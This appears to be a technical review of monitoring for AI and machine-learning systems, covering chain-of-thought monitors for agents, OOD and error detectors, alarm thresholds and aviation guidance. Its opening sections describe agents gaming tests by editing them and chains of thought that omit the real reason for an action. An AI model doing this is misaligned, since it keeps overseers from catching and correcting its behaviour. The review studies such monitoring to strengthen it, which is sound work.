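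The monitor is usually another language model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as one advanced agent reviewing the work of another. The reviewer can read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before acting), or both.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to repair a program until it passes all its tests, and the agent edits one of the tests. The edit alone is ambiguous because tests can contain mistakes. If the agent reasons in its chain of thought that the test contradicts the program's specification, the edit is probably justified. If it reasons that changing the test is quicker than fixing the program, the monitor should raise an alarm. Surprisal would help little, because such edits are predictable when an agent often takes shortcuts.

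*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed those that read only actions. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and the leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. According to the paper, developers could improve monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which gives similar capability but uses more computation in total. A weak monitor also improved when it had more computing time, and it improved faster if it could read the chain of thought.

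Reading everything an agent writes takes a lot of resources, so developers first use checks that need fewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's system for monitoring its own agents, which has five layers: activation probes, then a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and finally people.

### Is the reasoning a reliable record?

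A chain of thought helps a monitor only if it contains the considerations that determined the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organizations, calls monitoring chains of thought promising but imperfect, and warns that it may be fragile.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make a model's chain of thought less informative. A model that can solve problems without writing out the steps may omit them, and the more freely a model can control what its chain of thought contains, the weaker that text is as evidence of how it reached its answer. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain design changes, were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and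 training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

AISI's tests suggest the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening in leading models, some faster than the researchers had expected. This evidence is more direct than OpenAI's because it comes from testing the models that companies were about to release.

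The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The measure is mutual information, which here is how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output. For a model that is equally likely to answer yes or no, the mutual information is 1 bit if the chain of thought always reveals the answer, and 0 if the chain of thought would be the same either way. The training needs neither labels nor a monitor. It improved monitorability in three test models whose chains of thought had become less informative, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in other models. But a chain of thought can match the output without being complete. For example, an agent that edits a test could give a true but minor reason for the edit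 and leave out the main one.

### CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply the idea of an expectation model to AI systems in general, including ones that produce no chain of thought. CENTRY is a design for a monitor that learns how a system normally interacts with its environment, then repeats four steps inspired by predictive processing:

1. Predict the next observable interaction.
2. Measure the surprise, which is how far the actual interaction departs from the prediction.
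3. Explain the surprise by estimating whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely source.
4. Learn from the result by updating the predictive model.

In a probabilistic model, surprisal is the natural measure for the second step. Suppose an agent answers customers' questions and usually looks up one or two records for each. If CENTRY assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to an answer that requires 40 lookups, that answer has a surprisal of about 10 bits. A single such answer could be due to an unusual question, so CENTRY keeps a fast-changing estimate of the current interaction separate from three slow-changing estimates of risk, one for each source. The slow-changing estimates are meant to rise only if the surprising behaviour persists. CENTRY can then restrict the use of the component to which it attributes the behaviour.

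Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, so an outcome counts for more if it is more likely or more damaging. Each source has a limit, but the rule they adopt compares only the totals:

R_data + R_hardware + R_model ≤ B_data + B_hardware + B_model

If the limits are 3, 3 and 4 and the estimated risks are 6, 1 and 2, the total risk is 9 and the total limit is 10. The system passes, even though the risk from its data is twice what the designers allowed.

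Behaviour alone may not reveal the source of a risk. The 40 lookups could result from outdated records, a fault that makes the software repeat requests, or a change in the model. People also have to specify how harmful each outcome would be, which is hard when the system performs open-ended tasks.

Like other expectation models that keep learning, CENTRY could adapt to behaviour that slowly worsens. The slow-changing estimates might catch such a trend, but only if the monitor attributes the trend to rising risk and doesn't only adjust its predictions.

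Banerjee and Raju support CENTRY's design with an illustrative example and with theorems about properties such as how quickly it detects a change and how often it raises false alarms. The theorems hold only under stated assumptions, and the paper lists no experiments among its contributions, so CENTRY's performance on a real language model or agent is unknown.

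## Setting thresholds and responding to alarms

Someone has to decide how unusual a case must be before the system reacts, whichever of these monitors it uses. This is difficult mainly because failures are rare. Suppose a model makes a million predictions a day, of which 1,000 are anomalous, and a monitor catches 80% of the anomalous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 800 real alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only 1.6% of its alarms are real. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 846 hours to check a single day's alarms.

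A stricter threshold makes each alarm more reliable but misses more anomalies. The table shows this trade-off for this monitor, assuming the scores of ordinary and anomalous predictions follow two normal distributions with the same spread.

| Ordinary predictions flagged | Anomalies caught | Anomalies missed | Alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 200 | 50,750 | 1.6% |
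| 1% | 564 | 436 | 10,554 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 273 | 727 | 1,272 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 109 | 891 | 209 | 52% |

This monitor has an AUROC of about 0.96, which would look excellent in a research paper. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, so it doesn't measure the problem.

The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed anomaly does compared with a false alarm. Moving from the first row to the second avoids 39,960 false alarms but misses 236 more anomalies, which is about 169 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The move makes sense only if a missed anomaly does less harm than 169 false alarms. The figure is 31 for the next step and about 5 for the last. A film recommendation service might use the threshold in the last row, but an aircraft manufacturer probably would not.

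The share of alarms that are real also changes with conditions. If a sensor fault made anomalies ten times as common, about 14% of the alarms in the first row would be real.

### Choosing a threshold when future anomalies are unknown

An engineer needs examples of the anomalies the monitor will encounter to fill in such a table, and these are usually unavailable. The common rule, which needs only ordinary data, is to set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of ordinary cases. This fixes the false-alarm rate without accounting for how many failures the monitor misses.

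Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested what data engineers should use instead. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four scores (top probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and boxes) to get 24 monitors. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar images, three alterations (brightness, blur and coarser pixels) and three kinds of attack designed to fool the network. For each of the 216 pairs, they tuned the threshold on four sets of images:

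- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat used in the test
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

They then counted false alarms and missed failures on separate images. The monitor was meant to flag wrong predictions, whether or not the images were out-of-distribution (OOD).

To tune a threshold, software tries every possible value and keeps the one with the best result on a summary measure. Dang and colleagues used two. Recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor flags, specificity is the share of correct predictions that it accepts, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real:

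g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of 864 early runs, tuning with F1 produced a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every test image. This can happen when most of the tuning images are misclassified. If 90% are, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.95. Repeating examples from the smaller group until the correctly classified and misclassified images were roughly balanced prevented this. The g-mean avoids the problem because it is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

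Thresholds worked best when the tuning set included examples of the threat used in the test. This is a problem because monitors are supposed to protect against threats that nobody foresaw. Examples of other threats were a poor substitute. Tuning with g-mean on ordinary images alone gave better g-mean scores than tuning with F1 on ordinary images and other threats, and the F1 scores did not differ significantly. When the tuning set already held eight other threats, adding the test threat made no significant difference, apparently because its examples were too small a share of the total.

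Dang and colleagues therefore recommend tuning thresholds on ordinary images with g-mean when the threats are unknown. Thresholds tuned with g-mean also did better than the 95% rule on both summary measures, though they caused more false alarms. Because the study compares ranks across the 216 cases, it shows which method usually did better but not how many more errors a monitor would catch.

Another limitation of the recommendation is that the g-mean gives recall and specificity equal importance, however rare errors are. For the monitor in the first table, the g-mean is highest when the monitor flags about 11% of ordinary predictions, which would produce about 107,000 false alarms a day. When errors are rare, it is more practical to decide how many false alarms the system can tolerate, set the threshold accordingly, and check whether the monitor still catches enough errors to be worth using.

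In 2026, Podolinsky and colleagues also found that thresholds for robot monitors transferred poorly to new tasks. Naveed and colleagues found 19 sources that address thresholds or the quality of alarms, including some with thresholds that adapt over time, but still list choosing a threshold as an open problem. They suggest starting with a provisional threshold from past data and checking it on data from a later period. Engineers can then adjust it using the alarms that people confirmed or dismissed, together with a sample of cases that the monitor accepted. They need this sample to find failures that the monitor missed.

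### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues evaluate monitors by their effect on the whole system, using three measures adapted from earlier work by Guérin and others. Each is a share of all predictions:

- Safety gain is the share that are wrong and that the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that are wrong and that the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that are correct and that the monitor rejects.

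Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, so each error the monitor catches raises safety gain and lowers residual hazard by the same amount. If the anomalous predictions in the first table are the model's errors, the 5% threshold gives a safety gain of 0.08%, a residual hazard of 0.02% and an availability cost of 5%. This version of the measures treats every error as equally dangerous, whether the aircraft is three miles from the runway or about to touch down.

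### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their runway detector, a small model from the YOLO family of fast object-detection networks. They placed three monitors in series. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor checks four properties of the image, such as brightness. If both accept the image, the detector runs, and a box monitor, which serves as the OMS monitor, then checks the logits behind each detected runway.

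The researchers trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the area they covered together. An image counted as wrong if it had even one false or missed detection, and 20.2% of the test images did.

In the table, the last column is calculated from the other figures.

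| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images with a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
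| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the detector's errors, but they also rejected 39% of its correct predictions. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from combining them is close to the sum of their separate gains.

This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected images at random would complement each other too. About 20% of randomly rejected images would have wrong predictions, only slightly less than the 22% of images rejected by the ODD monitor and 21% of those rejected by the OOD monitor. Only the box monitor was clearly better than chance. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors.

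The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its stated conditions. Designers may want it to reject an image from outside those conditions even if the detector is right, but the measures count every such rejection against the monitor.

The OOD monitor's results also show that a threshold set on training data can raise many more alarms on new data. The monitor rejected 19% of the unaltered test images, whereas the paper's example cut-off of 1% per property would flag at most 4% of the training images. The test runways were all new, and differences in their surroundings may have caused many of the extra alarms.

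In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues made 15 altered versions of every test image, using five kinds of alteration at three strengths each. The alterations left the position readings unchanged, so the researchers tested only the OOD monitor and the box monitor. The table shows six of the 15 versions, with shares calculated from the reported figures.

| Alteration | Detector's error rate | Errors caught (OOD) | Correct predictions rejected (OOD) | Errors caught (OMS) | Correct predictions rejected (OMS) |
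|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In five of the 15 versions, the OOD monitor rejected every image. Its residual hazard was then zero, as it would be if the system were switched off. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. Their argument is reasonable for fog, which the written ODD excludes anyway. It is less convincing for mild noise, since the detector was still right on 68% of those images.

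The box monitor never caught much more than a third of the errors. On noisy images it was worse than chance, rejecting a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones. This is probably because it checks the logits behind each detected runway, so it may have nothing to check when noise keeps the detector from finding the runway. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the box monitor on the rest. They also acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct predictions for safety-critical use.

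### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to withhold the prediction. This is safe if the rest of the system can work without it for as long as the alarm lasts. A landing system that receives several images a second can skip one, but successive images look alike, so alarms are likely to come in long runs. The other software must also handle the missing prediction correctly. If a car's planning software treats a withheld detection as an empty road, withholding "pedestrian" could cause a collision.

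Switching to a simpler system is safe if the backup works under the conditions that caused the alarm and there is enough time to switch. A second network that uses the same camera could fail in the same fog. The backup also has to be more accurate than the model on the flagged cases, and it may not be when most alarms are false. Suppose the 50,750 alarms in the first row of the first table include 800 wrong predictions, and a backup is right 95% of the time. Switching to the backup at every alarm would replace 800 errors with about 2,540.

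Referring an alarm to a person is safe when that person has enough time, attention and independent information to judge the case. A radiologist, for example, can look at the original scan and the patient's history, but the operator in the 2018 Uber self-driving car crash had neither the time nor the attention. There also have to be enough people to review the alarms, and they may stop checking carefully if nearly every alarm is false.

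Saving a flagged case for retraining doesn't change the current prediction, so on its own this response is suitable only where a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse. Retraining also needs correct labels, because a model trained on its own wrong predictions will repeat them. It can't fix a sensor problem such as a dirty lens. If retraining changes the features or logits that the monitor uses, engineers have to set the threshold again.

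Engineers can combine these responses by setting several thresholds. With the monitor in the first table, the software could send the 209 most unusual predictions each day to a backup system and the next 1,063 to people, and store the other flagged cases for later study.

Naveed and colleagues list further responses to use once engineers have found the cause, such as returning to an earlier version of the model or cutting off a faulty data source. They recommend introducing automatic responses gradually. At first the software only suggests an action, then it acts with a person's approval, and it acts alone only after its choices have proved correct. It should also record its actions and be able to undo them.

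### What teams monitor in practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies, excluding work on language models. The studies most often monitored model performance, data drift and anomalies, and they usually detected drift with statistical tests or by measuring the distance between old and new data. Nearly half of the studies needed no true labels. Industry and other non-peer-reviewed sources cited declining performance and drift as reasons for monitoring about twice as often as academic papers, which put more weight on safety violations. Only one study monitored the model's value to the business and its users, and only one aimed to prevent alert fatigue, in which engineers ignore alarms because there are too many.

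The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues includes language models, and 50 of its 94 sources cover generative AI. The properties monitored most often were technical performance (such as response time and cost), changes in inputs, safety, and changes in predictions. Only two sources monitored concept shift. No source covered a whole system, from incoming data to effects on users.

The same review found that software usually detects problems and sends alarms, while people still investigate the causes and decide what to monitor. Finding the cause was the most commonly reported difficulty, in 31 sources, and 15 sources reported problems with thresholds and alarm quality. Software responded automatically less often, mainly by blocking unacceptable output from generative models and by retraining older kinds of model.

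These counts describe what sources report, which may differ from what most teams do. In the 2026 review, 39 of the 94 sources are websites for monitoring tools, and 45 of the 78 sources that present a method or tool do not formally evaluate it. The 2025 review excluded studies that only present a new method for detecting drift or OOD inputs, so it omits much of the research on scoring single predictions.

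### Aviation guidance

Aviation has much stricter safety targets than most industries. According to Valentin and colleagues, large passenger aircraft should have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, states that testing alone cannot show that a program has no errors. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because engineers can't trace a network's behaviour to a written specification.

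In its guidance on machine learning, EASA therefore asks for monitoring of the model's inputs, outputs and internal state, as well as evidence of how developers built and trained it, which EASA calls learning assurance. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA also recommends choosing training data that represent an operational design domain (ODD) specified beforehand by engineers.

EASA has begun to turn this approach into regulation. In November 2025 it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and opened a three-month consultation, and it plans a second proposal for 2026 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA describes the specifications as a response to the European Union's AI Act. They would first apply to the areas of aviation the Act identifies, and EASA wants to be able to extend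 the framework to others later.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA's framework for giving little guidance on how to meet some of its high-level objectives. In particular, developers have to translate assumptions about how the whole aircraft system will operate into requirements for the model and its neural networks. In the runway experiment, for example, the written ODD requires clear daylight and no fog, but the ODD monitor could not check for either because the dataset contained no weather information.

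## How well monitors catch errors, and whether they scale

Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs, so a monitor that detects every unfamiliar (OOD) input will still miss some wrong predictions. Guérin and colleagues measured how many it would miss, and checked whether the monitors best at detecting OOD inputs are also best at catching errors.

### A perfect OOD monitor

The experiments used three sets of ordinary images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The researchers paired each set with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. Three of the nine showed new classes, three held ordinary images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three held images altered to fool a network. Testing the 27 pairings on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 test cases.

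The researchers knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD monitor. When the OOD images showed new classes, the monitor's precision at catching errors was 1, because the network had no correct label to give them. Its median recall was below 0.93, so it usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors. For altered images and attacks, recall was even lower, and precision also fell considerably because the network classified many of those images correctly.

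These figures depend on the mix of images. The table uses invented image counts to show this for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 55.2% of brightened ones.

| Images | Wrong predictions | Errors caught by a perfect OOD monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary, 10,000 of new classes | 10,630 | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |
| 10,000 ordinary, 10,000 brightened | 5,110 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
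| 9,900 ordinary, 100 of new classes | 724 | 100 | 14% | 100% |

The last row is closer to what most systems encounter. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, most errors occur on ordinary images, and a perfect OOD monitor catches about one error in seven.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, boxes, top probability, energy, and the last two combined with ReAct. For each pair of monitors, they tested whether one did consistently better than the other across the 54 cases. The OOD results were not a reliable guide to which monitor caught errors best. Boxes clearly had the highest recall for wrong predictions but did not stand out in the OOD comparison. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when monitors were scored on errors. The comparison does not measure how many more errors an engineer would miss by choosing a monitor from its OOD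 results. It also somewhat overstates the performance of the five monitors that need a threshold, because each used the threshold with the best F1 score, which an engineer could not know beforehand.

A monitor meant to catch errors should not learn to accept training images that the model misclassifies, although an OOD monitor should treat them as normal. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Even a few such images can greatly enlarge a box, because their features tend to lie far from the rest of their class. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out, the average recall of a simple box monitor rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at 0.68.

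### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the scores used by OOD monitors don't measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Distance scores measure how far the classifier's features are from those of the training images, and scores based on logits or probabilities measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. An input from outside the training distribution can still have familiar features and get a confident label, because a classifier learns only what helps it separate its own classes.

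Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then gave it pictures of dogs. A network can tell cats from vehicles by features that dogs share, such as fur, and its training doesn't reward it for telling cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

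To test whether a better score could solve the problem, they gave a monitor information it would never have in use. They collected features for ordinary and OOD images from four networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and tested it on held-out images. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the groups on the harder datasets, including ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from the larger ImageNet collection that are not among the standard thousand.

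Because Li and colleagues used a linear classifier, their test does not establish their claim that the remaining error is "irreducible" for every method that uses those features. If ordinary inputs formed a cluster and OOD inputs a ring around it, distance from the centre would separate them perfectly, but no straight line could. The test is still good evidence that the features often lack the necessary information, as with the dogs.

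A second experiment showed that Mahalanobis distance can fail to use information that the features do contain. A network has hundreds or thousands of features, and only a few may differ between ordinary inputs and a particular kind of anomaly. Mahalanobis distance uses every feature, so variation in the irrelevant ones can hide the difference. When the researchers used the OOD images to pick the most useful combinations of features, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a selection that worked for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't make the right selection without knowing what the anomalies will look like.

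Ambiguity in ordinary images is also a problem for scores based on uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the ordinary images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as sure about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary images.

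### Attempts to repair the scores

Li and colleagues point out that this criticism also applies to ensembles. An ensemble's members tend to disagree about inputs unlike the training data, but they disagree less as the training set grows. With unlimited training data, all members would agree, yet OOD inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. The classifier represented uncertainty about its own weights, and it got worse at detecting OOD inputs as they gave it more training data.

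Another approach is to add an "other" class and train the network on examples of it. The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", because they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. The extra class therefore helps when engineers can collect examples similar to the anomalies that will occur.

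Engineers can also train a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of images from outside its known classes. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new classes but reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A monitor that needs this training could therefore cause new errors.

### Is catching errors the better goal?

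Guérin and colleagues' earlier argument for counting errors addresses part of this criticism. A monitor meant to stop wrong predictions does not have to decide where an input came from. It can sensibly measure uncertainty about the label, because the classifier may get an ambiguous photograph wrong.

One of Li and colleagues' tests shows the difference between detecting OOD inputs and detecting errors. They used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96% accurate on its usual kind of text. They then tried to detect sentence pairs based on image captions. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary pairs, four different scores accepted 95% or 96% of the caption pairs. Random guessing would have accepted 95%, so OOD detection failed completely. But the same three labels apply to captions, so accepting a caption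 pair was the right decision if the model judged it correctly.

The argument does not solve the problem with dogs, because a classifier without a label for dogs is wrong about every dog, and an error monitor has to catch those errors using the same features. Guérin and colleagues are right about how to evaluate a monitor, and their result is independent of the limit Li and colleagues identified on what a monitor can achieve against new classes.

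Li and colleagues partly agree, and advise developers to decide whether a model should cope with changed inputs or detect them. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, usually wants the model to keep working on the new images. Developers deliberately train networks to ignore changes such as shifts in position, so the networks' outputs are a poor way to detect those changes.

### Larger models

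If the features lack information, larger models trained on more varied data might supply it. Li and colleagues tested this with 12 networks, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which has about 1.1 billion parameters and learned from images from across the internet. Detection improved slowly with size. On ImageNet-OOD, even the linear classifier trained on both groups had an AUROC below 0.95 with the largest network, and the best of six practical scores did worse.

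The improvement was still substantial in practice. For a score that uses only the largest logit, FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 85% with ResNet-18 to 45% with the largest DINOv2 model. Even the better monitor missed 45% of the images from new classes, so it was far from reliable.

Barkley and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in May 2026, after testing 59 combinations of pretrained model and task. They left the pretrained models unchanged and used no class labels. One of their monitors measures a new input's Mahalanobis distance from the average of all ordinary features. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features to measure how typical a new input is. The table shows the AUROC for three sizes of the image model DINOv3. In the last two columns, the ordinary data is 200 ImageNet classes, and the AUROC is averaged over two sets of similar but new classes.

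| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | ImageNet vs similar classes, Mahalanobis | ImageNet vs similar classes, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

Using a larger model helped most when the new classes resembled the known ones, and it also made the choice of monitor less important. On the ImageNet task, the gap between the two monitors shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one. On house numbers, which even the small model detected almost perfectly, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell slightly as the model grew.

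The results for language were less consistent. The researchers used features from Qwen3, a family of language models, to detect requests outside an assistant's intended topics. As model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.856 to 0.903. In a test that compared film reviews with other text, it rose from 0.939 to 0.951, but BERT, a much older and smaller model, scored 0.965.

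The two studies differ more in their tasks than in their findings. Barkley and colleagues' ImageNet test had 200 known classes, while Li and colleagues' had a thousand, which makes a new object more likely to resemble a known class. The studies also measured different things. An AUROC of 0.887 is encouraging for a simple monitor, but it is below the ceiling of just under 0.95 that Li and colleagues found for their largest model on a different dataset. Detection can therefore improve with model size and still have a limit.

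How well a monitor detects unfamiliar objects also depends on the data its model was pretrained on. Some of the networks that Li and colleagues tested were pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, the source of the supposedly unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD. These networks were much better at detecting those images, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly differed. DINOv3 was trained on a vast number of web images, so it has probably seen most of the "new" classes in Barkley and colleagues' tests. This helps a monitor that must notice common objects missing from a short list of labels, but it is less reassuring for objects that are rare on the web, such as unusual road debris.

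Neither scaling study measured how many wrong predictions a monitor catches. Barkley and colleagues' monitors judge whether an input resembles a reference collection and don't check any prediction about it. If Guérin and colleagues are right, a monitor that scores better on this task won't necessarily catch more of a classifier's errors.

### Changing to a different network

Monitors can also do worse on newer networks, as SCALE and ASH do on some transformers. In tests by Kim and colleagues on five OOD datasets, SCALE's average FPR@95 was 39% on ResNet-50 but 87.5% on the transformer Swin-B. ASH's was 40% on ResNet-50 and 99% on Swin-B, where it did worse than guessing.

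The top probability was less impressive on ResNet-50, with an FPR@95 of 69%, but barely changed on Swin-B, at 66%. A company that switched from ResNet-50 to Swin-B and kept SCALE would lose most of its protection against new classes, even if the new classifier were more accurate. Engineers therefore need to retest the monitor, not just reset its threshold, whenever they change the model.

### Unfamiliar images in ImageNet's test set

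Many OOD tests are easier than they look because the unfamiliar images come from a different source, so a monitor may detect a difference in image quality or style instead of the new object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using images of new classes from ImageNet's own validation set, where people had mistakenly given them one of the thousand labels. For example, a fish called a Denison barb was labeled "electric ray".

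An earlier project had checked all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a label. For each of these, two trained annotators independently examined several kinds of evidence, including a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar known classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree on a verdict. The annotators found a known class in 962 images and could not settle another 980. The remaining 655 images show 522 different things that have no ImageNet label.

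The researchers tested 21 scores on each of eight supervised classifiers. The table gives the best FPR@95 for four of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy on known classes | Best FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 89.1% | 69.2% |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | 91.5% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.1% | 64.4% |

DINOv3-7B, using a version of Mahalanobis distance, had the best result of all eight but still accepted almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar images as normal. It is 22 times the size of EVA02-L but beat it by only 0.6 points, well within the sampling error of nearly 4 points for 655 images. On this test, size beyond a few hundred million parameters made no clear difference. These monitors probably perform a little worse than these results suggest, because the researchers picked the best of 21 scores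 after seeing the results.

Results vary widely between test datasets. With the best-performing anomaly score for each dataset, EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 1.2% on a set of unfamiliar plants, 16.9% on the carefully checked NINCO dataset and 48.2% on the hardest earlier dataset. Some of the older datasets include images of known classes by mistake. This makes monitors look worse than they are, because accepting such an image counts as a miss. Using cleaned samples of 11 older datasets lowered the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

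Fi-ImageNet-1k is not a representative sample of new objects either. It contains only images that people once mistook for a known class, which makes them harder than usual. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as a different breed. The classifiers' training images were labelled in a similar way and probably contain similar mistakes, so the classifiers may have learned to assign some of these objects to known classes. The result shows how monitors perform on the hardest new classes, and an average user would see better performance.

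These images are also a realistic mix of familiar and unfamiliar content. With an accuracy of 90.1%, DINOv3-7B would misclassify roughly 4,800 of the 48,365 images that show known classes. Even a perfect detector of new classes would catch only the 655 images that show new classes, or about 12% of all errors. This is close to the 14% in the invented example with one new-class image in a hundred.

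### Giving the monitor names for unfamiliar things

Among the monitors that engineers could use in practice, the lowest FPR@95 in the study was 51.2%. It came from SigLIP2-g, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, combined with a method called NegLabel. NegLabel compares the image with the names of the known classes and also with a long list of other names. The anomaly score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the other names:

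s(x) = Σ_other a / (Σ_known a + Σ_other a)

Here a = exp(similarity/0.01), so a difference of 0.01 in similarity changes a by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose a picture of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.32 to "Denison barb", and all other names are negligible. The value of a is 7.4 times as large for "Denison barb" as for "electric ray", and the score is 0.88. If "Denison barb" is not on the list and the best alternative has a similarity of 0.27, the score is 0.05, and the monitor accepts the picture as an electric ray.

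The monitor's performance therefore depends on the list of names. The researchers tried names from WordNet, a dictionary database, and asked the language model GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each known class. They also tried the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar things, which a real monitor would not have.

| Other names on the list | FPR@95, average of eight models | FPR@95, SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
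| None (best score without a list) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 names from WordNet | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 names from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Both lists | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The correct names | 13.8% | 6.0% |

With the correct names, SigLIP2-g missed only 6% of the images, so its features must contain most of the information the monitor needs. This supports Li and colleagues' finding about irrelevant features, which was that the difficulty often lies in identifying the differences that matter.

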